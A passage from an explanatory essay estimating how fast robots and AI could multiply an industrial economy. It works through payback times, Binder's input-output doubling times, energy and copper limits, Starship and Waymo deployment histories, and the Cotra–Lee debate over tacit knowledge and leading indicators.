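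| | Davidson and Hadshar | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the robot | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Pay of the worker it replaces | $40,000 a year | $30 an hour |
| Working time | 3 times a person's | 8,760 hours a year (nonstop) |
| Output per hour | Twice an average worker's | The same as a worker's |
| Value of its work | $240,000 a year | About $263,000 a year |
| Payback time | 5 months | 6 weeks |

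The two robots do work of almost equal value in a year, so nearly all of the gap comes from their difference in price. At $30,000, Davidson and Hadshar's robot would pay for itself in six and a half weeks.

Both calculations also assume that robots work at least as fast as people, whereas Epoch AI estimates that today's robots are 3 to 10 times slower. A $100,000 robot working nonstop at a third of human speed would take nearly 14 months to earn back its price at Binder's wage. At a tenth of human speed, it would take almost four years. Durability matters as much as speed. If Binder's robot wore out after a month, it would have earned only about $22,000, less than it cost. Musk says Tesla still has to prevent its robots from wearing out that quickly.

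### Why payback time is not doubling time

If robots could turn their earnings into new robots immediately, the stock would double in less than the payback time, because the new robots would start earning too. With a payback time P, the stock would grow at a rate of 1/P and double in

P × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 P,

so a payback time of five months would mean doubling every three and a half months.

But the money a robot earns can buy another robot only if someone makes one. The payback time also depends on wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful. If an hour of manual work were worth $3 instead of $30, Binder's robot would need about 14 months to pay for itself, even though it could build as much as before.

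The largest correction is for factories. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a robot's price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the robot population doubles in a year, the number of factories has to double too, and each new robot's share of the factory cost is about ten times as large.

Suppose the factory accounts for $20,000 of the $100,000 price. With a doubling time of one year, each robot would really cost $80,000 + $200,000 = $280,000, more than the $240,000 it earns in that time. With a doubling time of two years, it would cost $180,000 and earn $480,000. Cost and earnings are equal at a doubling time of about 13 months, more than twice the original payback time.

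Davidson and Hadshar also expect builders to charge much more to put up a factory in weeks. The two corrections raise their estimate to one or two years. They then cut it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost today. They trust this method less than their other one, which starts from the factories.

### What American factories produce

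Their other method compares how much factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. If $1 billion of factories and machines could make $1 billion of new ones in a year, the stock could double in about a year.

The note gives figures for US manufacturing in 2022 of $2.6 billion of value produced and $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both should be in trillions. Opportimes (2026), a business news site, lists Commerce Department figures that put the value added by US manufacturing that year at $2,650 billion, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026) gives $2,281 billion in 2017 prices. A single advanced chip factory can cost more than $5.4 billion, so the capital figure must be in trillions too. The slip doesn't affect the result, because the ratio is the same:

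$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years.

The formulas in the note's summary table are also inverted. They divide yearly output by capital, and a robot's yearly wage by its cost, while the text correctly divides capital by yearly output and cost by yearly wage.

The original factories would need about 2.1 years to produce their own value. If new factories start work as soon as they are finished, the stock of factories doubles in 2.1 × 0.69 ≈ 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar don't make this adjustment, but they get a doubling time of about a year or less by assuming that AI would make factories two to four times as productive.

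The method also treats wages as money the factories could reinvest. The note says labour is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of employees* (2025) supports that, putting manufacturing pay at $1.25 trillion in 2022, or 47% of value added. Robots would free most of that money only if they were much cheaper than the workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect the saving from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of the robots.

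A more serious weakness is that the figures cover only manufacturing. New factories also need mines, power stations and builders. Power stations need far more capital for each dollar of output than factories do, so counting only manufacturing makes the loop look faster than it would be.

### How input-output tables work

All those industries appear in the input-output tables that Binder used to work out which jobs an automated economy would need. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining a dollar's worth of aluminium requires. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the US would need in 1950 and, according to Binder, came within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

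A toy economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. It needs no workers, and nothing wears out.

| Industry | Machines it uses | What it makes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steelworks | 100 | 1,000 tonnes of steel, all for the machine shop |
| Machine shop | 50 | 100 new machines, each from 10 tonnes of steel |

The economy has 150 machines and makes 100 more each year. If two-thirds of the new machines go to the steelworks and one-third to the machine shop, both industries grow at the same rate:

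g = 100 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.67 per year.

This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in making more of itself. The doubling time is

ln 2 ÷ g = 0.69 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.04 years.

The machine shop's 50 machines make 100 a year, enough to double their own number every four months. Doubling all the machines in the economy takes three times as long because most of them make steel. If a tenth of all machines wore out each year, 15 of the 100 new ones would be replacements, and the doubling time would rise to 1.2 years.

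### What Binder found

*The AI Industrial Explosion* does this calculation for 398 American industries, using tables from 2017. Binder added two industries, one making robots and one supplying AI computing, and had them replace all human labour. He found the mix in which every industry could grow at the same rate. The table gives doubling times for physical output, in years, converted from the growth rates in his May 2026 revision. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

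| Assumption added | Today's working hours | Nonstop shifts, with stops for maintenance | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mines and energy need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and installation take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume nearly half the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

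Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, since machines would rarely stop but would still need to cool down and have their tools changed.

In his August article, Binder gives simpler doubling times: about a year, well under two years with construction delays, and 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output. The 20-month figure appears to leave out construction delays, because reinvesting half of output doubles the doubling time, and 20 months is twice ten months. The last row of the table is a better guide to what would happen because it includes both the delays and the lower reinvestment. Its doubling times of 1.2 to 3 years correspond to growth in physical output of about 26% to 77% a year.

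Robots make up only 1.4% of output in this economy and data centres 0.5%, so the price of robots matters much less here than in the payback calculations. Construction makes up nearly a fifth, and machinery 17%, compared with about 1% today. Binder wrote in an August article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but by his own revised figures it would lengthen the doubling time by about 70%. At today's working hours, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

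The tenfold case also applies to robots that work at a tenth of human speed, because they cost ten times as much for each hour of human work they replace. If robots could do every job but only at that speed, the economy could still double about every two years, before allowing for construction delays and consumption. Slow robots would do much less to prevent an industrial explosion than robots that couldn't do some jobs at all.

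Construction delays matter because materials in a half-finished factory produce nothing. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the resources put into a two-year project could have more than doubled if used elsewhere. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders add materials gradually, so a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction, which Denain and Rivière consider usual for a robot factory in China. With nonstop shifts, raising the average wait to two years for buildings and six months for equipment increases the doubling time from about 0.9 to 1.5 years.

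### Why the first doubling takes longer

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for growth this fast, with plenty of restaurants, offices and shops but few factories that make machine tools. Binder modelled the transition, starting from the current American economy on the day AGI arrives. In the model, electricity generation, which is slow and expensive to expand, would double in about four years and then again in another two. The number of robots made would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

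The toy economy behaves the same way. Suppose it starts with 140 of its 150 machines in the steelworks and only ten in the machine shop, and the steelmaking machines can't be moved to the machine shop. At its starting rate, it can make only 20 new machines in the first year, and most of its steel capacity is idle. If every new machine goes to the machine shop until the two industries are in balance, the first doubling takes about a year and a half, and the second takes a year.

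During this phase, the old economy funds a new, automated sector. Suppose the automated sector grows by 60% a year, compounded continuously, and needs $2 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, roughly the ratio in US manufacturing. If the old economy invests 10% of its output in the automated sector every year, the two will be the same size after about 4.3 years. At 1%, this takes 8 years, and at 0.1%, nearly 12. Cutting investment a hundredfold less than triples the wait because the automated sector soon supplies most of its own growth. A government that wanted to prevent an industrial explosion would therefore have to do more than discourage investment; it would have to keep it extremely low.

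Binder's transition starts with AI that can already run every machine. If AGI arrives before anyone has built a durable robot hand, someone would have to develop one before the transition could start. The build-out could go faster than he estimates if companies build millions of robots and automate many factories before AGI arrives.

### Speeding up with experience

The estimates so far assume that technology does not improve, so they leave out the experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots and other machines become twice as easy to make, they can multiply twice as fast. They looked at how many times production had to double in various industries before costs halved. It took about 3 doublings for the economy as a whole, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy, but only 0.2 for computer chips, which they treat as an outlier. The 20% fall in cost per doubling that Todd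 used for robots also implies about 3. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

Call that number n, and suppose the first doubling takes a year. The first n doublings take n years, the next n take half as long, and so on. The total time is

n + n/2 + n/4 + … = 2n years.

If n is between 1 and 5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 2 to 10 years. Physical growth has limits, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how much the timescale depends on n.

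| Doublings before growth speeds up twofold | Time to grow 8-fold | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Total for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 3 years | 5.4 years | 6 years |
| 5 | 3 years | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| Growth never speeds up | 3 years | 10 years | No limit |

Learning from experience hardly changes the first eightfold increase unless n is very small. It matters little for forecasting when robots will first transform the economy, but a great deal for forecasting what happens five years later.

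Davidson and Hadshar extended the trend to the physical limit. If each robot used as little power as a human body, 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could run about 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoids made by 2025, or 30 doublings. The doubling time by then would be a few days with n = 5 and less than a second with n = 1. No factory could build a robot in under a second, so the trend must break down long before then.

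Cheaper robots alone would barely speed up the loop. In Binder's calculation, making both robots and computing free shortens the doubling time only from about 10.5 months to 9.8, because most of the capital is in buildings, machinery and metalworks. Doubling the growth rate would also require making those about twice as easy to produce, and construction would have to speed up. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow-improving type of capital could hold back the rest. The most important experience curve may therefore be the one for building power stations. People who expect superintelligence can still argue for a small n, since a superintelligence might learn far more from each generation of factories than human engineers do.

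Binder's assumption that methods stay fixed is conservative for another reason, which Binder notes: companies designed their present methods around human workers and human wages. An automated mine would need no driver's cabs or canteens, and its owner could choose cheap equipment that wears out quickly over expensive equipment that lasts for decades. But the assumption is also optimistic, because it implies that thousands of new plants would immediately run as well as established ones.

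### Energy and raw materials

Oil would run short first. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, people have already extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, roughly half of what is recoverable. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment with today's methods would take another 700 to 1,000 billion. Reaching five times today's stock would take at least 2,500 billion, far more than the 1,500 billion left. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

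The economy would therefore probably have to switch to electricity within a doubling or two. With nonstop shifts and costs projected for 2030, Binder's doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.4 with nuclear power, or 1.5 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. If construction delays and consumption slowed a solar economy by the same proportion as in his main results, output would take a little over three years to double. A reader of the series pointed out that four hours of storage wouldn't keep a steelworks running through the night, so the true doubling time for solar could be longer.

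Metals are less of a problem, though copper comes closest to being one. The ore that miners dig contained about 2% copper in 1900 and now contains about 0.5%. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would mean mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that mines would then need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times the size of today's. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times more energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron, which matters more to a growing industrial economy, is abundant. Mining is such a small part of the economy that poorer metal ores would slow growth only slightly.

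The tables may hide shortages of particular products. One reader suspected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, since chip factories are complicated and take years to build. Binder replied that chips were a small share of the capital required, but accepted that he could have missed a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Precision gears could be another example. Spending on them is a tiny share of the economy, so an average for the machinery industry is almost no guide to how quickly gear makers could expand. But a shortage of one part would probably slow growth more in the early years than in later ones, because it would give investors a strong reason to build more factories for that part.

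### Who would want so much

Another reader asked who would buy all this output, if nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings. After that, growth would depend on people wanting new kinds of goods, or on competition between companies and between countries. A country whose industry doubles every year would have four times the output of an equal rival that started two years later, which would be a strong military reason to keep reinvesting.

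That argument is about incentives and is less certain than the calculations of what industry could physically do. The blogger Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair, because an input-output table can't show whether voters would accept so much construction, or whether robots will ever be able to repair a power station.

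### What economists dispute

Many economists expect AI to have a far smaller effect on growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which the tasks that still need people hold back all the others. They base the pace of automation on American history. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

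These results conflict less directly with Binder's than they seem to, because Jones and Tonetti's model also produces an explosion once machines have taken over the last tasks. Binder measures time from that point, while Jones and Tonetti estimate when it will come. Their estimate depends on how fast automation happened in the past, which they measured partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a method they call "heroic". Past automation, such as tractors and spreadsheets, may also be a poor guide to AI that can learn any job.

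In the fastest scenario Jones considered in a talk, economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, responding in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30%, mainly because of earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes bottlenecks.

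A second objection, which doesn't depend on dates, is that AI won't create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out. Binder's method can't account for land, since it counts only things that industry can produce. Factories cover a small part of the Earth's surface, so land is unlikely to stop the first few doublings, though local opposition could make sites hard to get. The post also notes that software is only about 2% of the US economy, so making it free would not produce enormous growth. That is a good argument against expecting explosive growth from AI without robots, but it doesn't apply to machines that can do the work in the other 98% of the economy.

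The two sides also measure different things. Economists usually forecast GDP, which values goods at their prices, while Binder forecasts physical output. If steel production rose eightfold and the price fell to an eighth, people would spend no more on steel than before. GDP could therefore grow more slowly than the number of factories and machines during an industrial explosion.

Disagreements about how fast robots could build more robots have a limited effect on timelines. Once growth is under way, physical output would increase tenfold in 3.3 years if it doubled every year, and in ten years if it doubled every three. That difference of less than seven years is small compared with the decades between a forecast that machines will do all physical work in the 2030s and Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, in which people are still doing essential work in 2075.

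## Why working robots may spread slowly

Those calculations assume that machines can do the work and that owners put them to use. Lee, whose median date for self-sufficient AI is fifty years away, thinks it takes a long time to get from a convincing prototype to a large robot workforce. In Cotra and Lee's interview, he describes a prototype that may have cost a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. A human body, by contrast, can work in a wide range of situations for decades. Lee bases his view mostly on his reporting about delivery robots and self-driving cars, which worked long before they spread widely.

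### Starship's delivery robots

Starship Technologies makes small six-wheeled robots that carry food along pavements. About six years before the interview, Lee went to see them at George Mason University, where they delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote an article suggesting they would soon be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots are not everywhere, and Lee says he can't tell exactly why. He suspects the reasons are a mixture of the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, the cost of the people who maintain them, and low profits.

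When Starship Technologies launched its campus service, it planned to deploy 1,000 robots that year, according to BusinessGreen's *The delivery robots are coming*. Starship Technologies (2026) says it started on US campuses in 2018 and now has just over 3,000 robots in eight countries. Either it missed the original target or its fleet has grown by only about 16% a year since then.

In June 2026 the company announced that it would leave American universities, where it served more than 60 campuses, and move over 1,200 robots to grocery delivery. Its chief executive, Ahti Heinla, told Food On Demand that the robots can be transferred but the operational model can't, because campus work is seasonal and depends on contracts, while grocery delivery runs all year and needs different infrastructure and partners. Robots can evidently do the campus job, since Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads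 to campus* (2026) reports that 125 robots from a rival, Avride, made nearly 235,000 deliveries at Ohio State University in the last academic year.

Profits may be improving. Heinla says a robot delivers groceries for $3–4 less than a courier. Stenlund (2026), in *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*, reports that after twelve years of development Starship says it is close to delivering for under £1. Each robot at Ohio State makes about 12 deliveries on a typical day. A grocery robot that busy all year would save $13,000 to $17,500. That is a good return on a small machine, but 3,000 of them would save only about $40–50 million a year, which Starship would have to share with the shops. The business already seems to work at scale in Finland, where 800 robots make about a fifth of all grocery deliveries.

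Delivery robots are unwelcome in some places. San Francisco has restricted them and Toronto has taken them off its pavements, although they are popular in China, Japan and South Korea, according to וולמן (2026) in *שליחות קטלנית 2026*. Starship suspended its service in Sheffield after vandalism and complaints about privacy and jobs, as Тітаренко reports in *Повстання проти машин*.

### Waymo's rare failures

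Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had self-driving cars on public roads in 2009. Lee says that about ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%. But it was very hard to predict how long that improvement would take.

Going from 99% to 99.99% reliability means removing 99 of every 100 failures, and engineers seldom see the situations that cause the last few. If something happens once in a million miles, a test fleet that drives 10,000 miles a week will encounter it about once every two years. Waymo's cars now drive 6 million miles a week without a driver, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, so they would encounter it about six times a week. A large fleet can therefore improve much faster than a small one, but a company can't responsibly deploy a large fleet until its cars are already quite safe.

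Waymo's service grew quickly once its cars were good enough. Paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026 (Oh, Sherwood News), doubling about every seven months. The service covered six metropolitan areas in February 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 15 in November. Most of the delay therefore came before the cars worked well enough, which supports Lee's point about rare failures more than his point about the time needed to scale up.

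Growth in rides then seems to have slowed. In November Waymo was still reporting "over half a million" rides a week, and FutureSearch estimates the actual number at 550,000 to 700,000. If that is right, rides would take between one and a half and five years to double at the rate since March. Waymo had aimed for a million a week by the end of 2026 (Technology Magazine, *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*). It had 4,488 vehicles in late November, and wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

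A few failures have had large effects. On November 11, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone on Highway 101, and a driver had filmed another Waymo trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also recalled all 4,488 vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and it has no final fix for the problem (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026). A separate recall concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues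 Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

In May, Waymo said its cars passed safely through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, as SFist (2026) reported. Even if all 11 failures had happened in a single month, the cars would have failed in about one of every 27,000 construction zones, a success rate above 99.99%. The success rate on freeways alone was probably lower, since many of those zones would have been on city streets. Still, the failures were enough to take the whole fleet off the freeways, although the same failure rate would be superb for a robot that folds laundry.

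Waymo's former rival Cruise fared worse. It began commercial service in San Francisco in 2022 and withdrew its whole fleet the next year after its handling of one accident, according to Fortune (2024).

### What driverless cars can teach us about factory robots

Most factory robots can be less reliable than a self-driving car. A robot arm that can't complete a task can usually stop and call a person for help, as Amazon's Vulcan does, but a car can't safely stop in the middle of a freeway. The reliability a robot needs depends on what each failure costs. Suppose a robot handles 1,000 parts a day. If each failure wastes a $1 part, 99% reliability costs the owner $10 a day on average. If each failure stops a production line and costs $1,000, even 99.99% reliability costs $100 a day on average.

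A factory owner can also keep strangers out, control the lighting and arrange the parts. Safety rules still apply, but the owner doesn't need a city's permission every time a robot starts a new job.

In other respects, self-driving is an easy case. Driving is one skill, while a general-purpose robot needs thousands. Waymo also started with ordinary cars, which were already durable and which mechanics knew how to repair. Humanoid makers have to develop the body and the software together. Robots that do one repetitive factory job will therefore probably take less time than Waymo's fifteen years, but robots that repair whatever breaks could take longer.

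Binder blames Waymo's slow expansion on its AI's weak general intelligence. Waymo has to map each new city and build custom software for it, which he thinks would be unnecessary for an AI as intelligent as a person. The recent failures support his view, because most human drivers would understand a row of cones or an officer's raised hand without special training. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* describes a similar failure in Tallinn in October, when a robot crossed on a red light and caused a bus driver to brake sharply. Up to nine passengers were hurt. Starship blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the signals lined up.

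Better intelligence would have helped less with the other obstacles. It wouldn't have stopped people in Sheffield from vandalising robots or turned a seasonal campus contract into a year-round business, and it would have done little about motors wearing out.

### Repairs and the last worker

Whether Lee's robot with the worn-out elbow motor could pay for itself depends on how fast it works. Suppose Binder's $30,000 robot, which does $30-an-hour work around the clock, spent every other week in a workshop and needed $1,000 of repairs each time. At human speed it would earn about $131,000 a year, spend $26,000 on repairs and pay for itself in three and a half months. At a quarter of human speed, with the same repair costs, it would earn only about $33,000 a year, and payback would take more than four years.

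Repairs also take labour. If each repair takes a technician four hours, a technician who works 40 hours a week can look after 20 of these robots, so a million robots would need 50,000 technicians. If each robot needed only one repair a year, about 2,000 technicians would be enough. Robots could eventually do the repairs, but repair is the kind of work that Binder considers hardest to automate.

For most tasks, Lee expects a simple machine and a person to be cheaper than a robot that does everything. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year and can serve ten simple machines by bringing them parts and clearing jams, so the labour costs $6,000 a year per machine. Replacing the machines with humanoids that need no help would make financial sense only if each humanoid cost at most $6,000 a year more than the machine it replaced. If the worker could serve a hundred machines, the limit would fall to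 $600.

The company could instead buy one humanoid to replace the helper, which would save the full $60,000. But the helper does whatever the machines can't, so this is likely to be the hardest job in the building to automate. Lee therefore expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job, hire people for the rest and expand the whole system. Similarly, Waymo's cars have no drivers, but Stumpf notes that Waymo needs more remote staff as its fleet grows.

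### The tasks left over

A remaining role for people need not prevent very fast growth. Binder's example of one task in twenty follows from a simple formula. If people must still do a share h of today's labour, each unit of output needs only h times as much human work as before. The same workforce can therefore support

1/h

times as much output before it runs out of people. That is twentyfold growth if h is 5% and a hundredfold if h is 1%. If output doubled every year, the economy would reach those limits after 4.3 and 6.6 years. Binder expects that by the time a machine economy had grown twentyfold, people would probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks.

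Lee answers that the remaining tasks are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of work its robots can't do, that person has to be at the mine.

The formula assumes that everyone who loses a job to a machine can take any remaining job, anywhere. If only a share m of them can, the limit on growth becomes

(h + m(1 − h)) ÷ h.

| Displaced workers who can take the remaining jobs | Growth limit if 5% of labour remains | Growth limit if 1% remains |
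|---|---|---|
| All | 20-fold | 100-fold |
| Half | 10.5-fold | 50.5-fold |
| One in ten | 2.9-fold | 10.9-fold |
| None | No growth | No growth |

Lee's objection therefore matters a lot if people must still do 5% of the labour and few displaced workers can move or retrain. If people must do only 1%, output could still grow about elevenfold even if nine in ten displaced workers can't take up the remaining work.

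Scattered tasks also leave people idle. Suppose a mine with 100 workers automates 99% of their labour. The remaining work would occupy only one person, but it might include small amounts of electrical work, welding and drilling at unpredictable times. If the mine has to keep five specialists on site, it still needs 5% of its original workforce. AI coaching could let one person cover several trades, and remote-controlled machines could let one specialist cover several mines, so this problem should shrink as AI improves. It would shrink least for work that takes years of physical practice.

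Binder and Lee are partly answering different questions. Binder asks how much the economy could grow, and it could grow a lot while still needing a small human workforce. Lee is forecasting AI that can do without people entirely. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so 1% of them would be 35 million people. An economy that relied on those 35 million could be many times larger than today's and still collapse if they disappeared.

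While human helpers are plentiful, companies have little reason to spend heavily on replacing the last few. As the economy approached its limit, helpers would become scarce and expensive, so automating their work would become more profitable. Self-sufficient AI might then arrive soon after the shortage began, or the shortage might last for years if the tasks were difficult to automate.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

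Lee's other worry is that AI wouldn't know enough to run the machines. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan have very specific tacit knowledge, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Lee sees similar cases throughout the economy.

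Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge through reinforcement learning, because automating the workers' jobs is profitable. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned whether the profits would be so large. He thought chip factories had probably already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix machines. Replacing those people would save their salaries but might not speed up production much. Cotra answered that the money would come from building more factories, because AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their chips. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable. But he suspected that they might be difficult to build in America because they require expertise that is hard to write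 down, rather than because of a shortage of manual labor.

The thought experiment is harsher than a normal transition because it removes every expert at once, when AI could otherwise learn from them for years. Lee concedes that some AI might already hold the information by then. Cotra's argument from profit is convincing for a leading chip factory, but less so for a small firm that makes one unusual valve. There, AI might have to rely on trial and error. If a wrong setting shows up only when someone tests the finished chips two months later, twelve attempts in a row would take two years. But once an AI had found the right setting, the company could copy that knowledge to every factory at once, which it can't do with a Taiwanese engineer's knowledge. A gradual handover would therefore probably add years to the forecast, while a sudden loss of every expert could add decades.

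### Whether institutions set the pace

Robotaxis and delivery robots serve the public in the street, where regulators and passers-by can obstruct them. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that she expects only a short delay in the AI industry, partly because it is neither highly regulated nor consumer-facing. AI companies could also take over the work of suppliers who adopt AI too slowly. She expects earlier AI systems to be running much of the supply chain by the time AI is capable of self-sufficiency, so companies could add the newest ones quickly.

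Cotra's argument is strongest for data centres and chip design, and weaker for mines and power lines, where companies need permits and many of the machines are old. Clara Collier, who interviewed her, also objected that chips and power stations need thousands of components, and that nobody has much incentive to automate the production of each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. They won't solve it if they continue to transfer skills as poorly as robots do now.

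Binder accepts that adoption and regulation will slow the spread of robots, but he doesn't think they will stop it. Since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he regards a few years of adoption as a "rounding error". He also expects AI workers to fit into companies more like newly hired skilled staff than like a new kind of machine. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state, and if the United States banned them, China would gain a much larger industrial base.

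Starship's experience partly supports this, since its robots do well in Finland regardless of what Toronto decides. Waymo's experience is evidence against it. An order from one state led the company to stop using freeways nationwide, because all its cars shared the same problem. A robot maker whose machines all run the same software could likewise have to restrict them everywhere after a serious accident in one factory.

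AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* expects adoption to take decades, not the few years that Binder allows. If that is right, better robots would do little to speed up adoption at a company that still has to redesign its work, train its managers and decide who is liable for accidents. Heinla's remark about the operational model is a small example. The argument is less persuasive where new companies can replace old ones instead of waiting for them to change. Waymo didn't need taxi firms to reorganise, and its rides grew tenfold in under two years once its cars were good enough, though it still needed California's permission to use freeways.

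## Which measurements would narrow the disagreement

Evidence can settle arguments about robots only if the two sides expect to see different things. Here, the fast view is that robots will be able to do most manual work by the early 2030s, and the slow view is that they won't be able to before the mid-2040s. Another video of a robot folding shirts would be almost no help in deciding between these views, because both sides expect plenty of such videos.

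Suppose instead that an observation has a probability of 0.6 if the fast view is right and 0.15 if the slow view is right. (These numbers are only for illustration.) By Bayes' theorem, someone who gives the two views even odds should multiply those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

1:1 × (0.6 ÷ 0.15) = 4:1,

which is a probability of 80% for the fast view. If the observation fails to appear, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.85, and the probability drops to 32%.

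One such observation would move a sceptic who starts at 10% to 31% and an enthusiast who starts at 90% to 97%, leaving them still far apart. After three independent observations of the same strength, they would be at 88% and 99.8%. Sales of humanoids and sales of the gears inside them would count as little more than one observation, since robot makers buy the gears.

Both people also have to accept the 0.6 and the 0.15 in advance, or the loser can explain the result away. Holson came close to doing this with his Humanoid Olympic Games. He told Scientific American that the challenges were partly a prediction, and that he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. After robots did both with cameras alone, he brought forward his forecast of when a robot could do something useful in a home, even as a demonstration. The videos gave no evidence of how long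 it takes to turn a demonstration into a product.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that good indicators are hard to find because they must come early enough for people to act on them and be hard for sceptics to dismiss. Benchmark scores come early but are easy to dismiss, whereas a mine that ran for a year without staff would convince nearly everyone but would come rather late.

### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

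In an interview, Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would need to see in the next two or three years. Cotra wants a graph tracking the quality of robot hands and the rate at which factories make humanoids. If hands are still poor, she wants to know whether engineers could build a great one for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle is cost, which might fall along an experience curve. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, there is no cost trend to extrapolate. She also expects general-purpose robot software to improve meaningfully within a couple of years, and would push back her dates for the robot path if it stagnated.

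Lee would watch the number of humanoids and what they can do, and particularly how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. He thinks strength on one measure can partly make up for weakness on another. The cost of an hour of human-equivalent work combines several of these factors. For example, a $30,000 robot that works at half human speed and lasts 10,000 hours does 5,000 hours' worth of human work, at $6 an hour before repairs and electricity. A robot at the same price that works at a quarter of human speed and lasts 1,000 hours does only 250 hours' worth, at $120 an hour.

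Their main disagreement is about specialised machines. Lee calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine", whereas Cotra counts any machine that takes over part of the work of producing AI. Suppose that by 2030 fixed arms, self-driving diggers and inspection drones do half of what people now do in chip factories and power stations, but humanoids are still rare. Cotra would see this as progress towards self-sufficient AI, while Lee would see it as what he predicted, with companies automating most of each job and hiring people for the rest. If humanoids were replacing a growing share of workers, Lee could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so.

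Cotra accepts that the last step might require humanoids or something more exotic, so she and Lee disagree mostly about how much we can learn from the earlier steps. One useful measurement, whatever shape the robots take, is how long a mine, factory or power station can run without anyone going in. If that time grew from days to months at many sites, Lee would have good reason to choose an earlier date, even if none of the sites had a humanoid. If it stayed at a day or two while the number of robots grew, the last few percent of the work would look as hard as he says.

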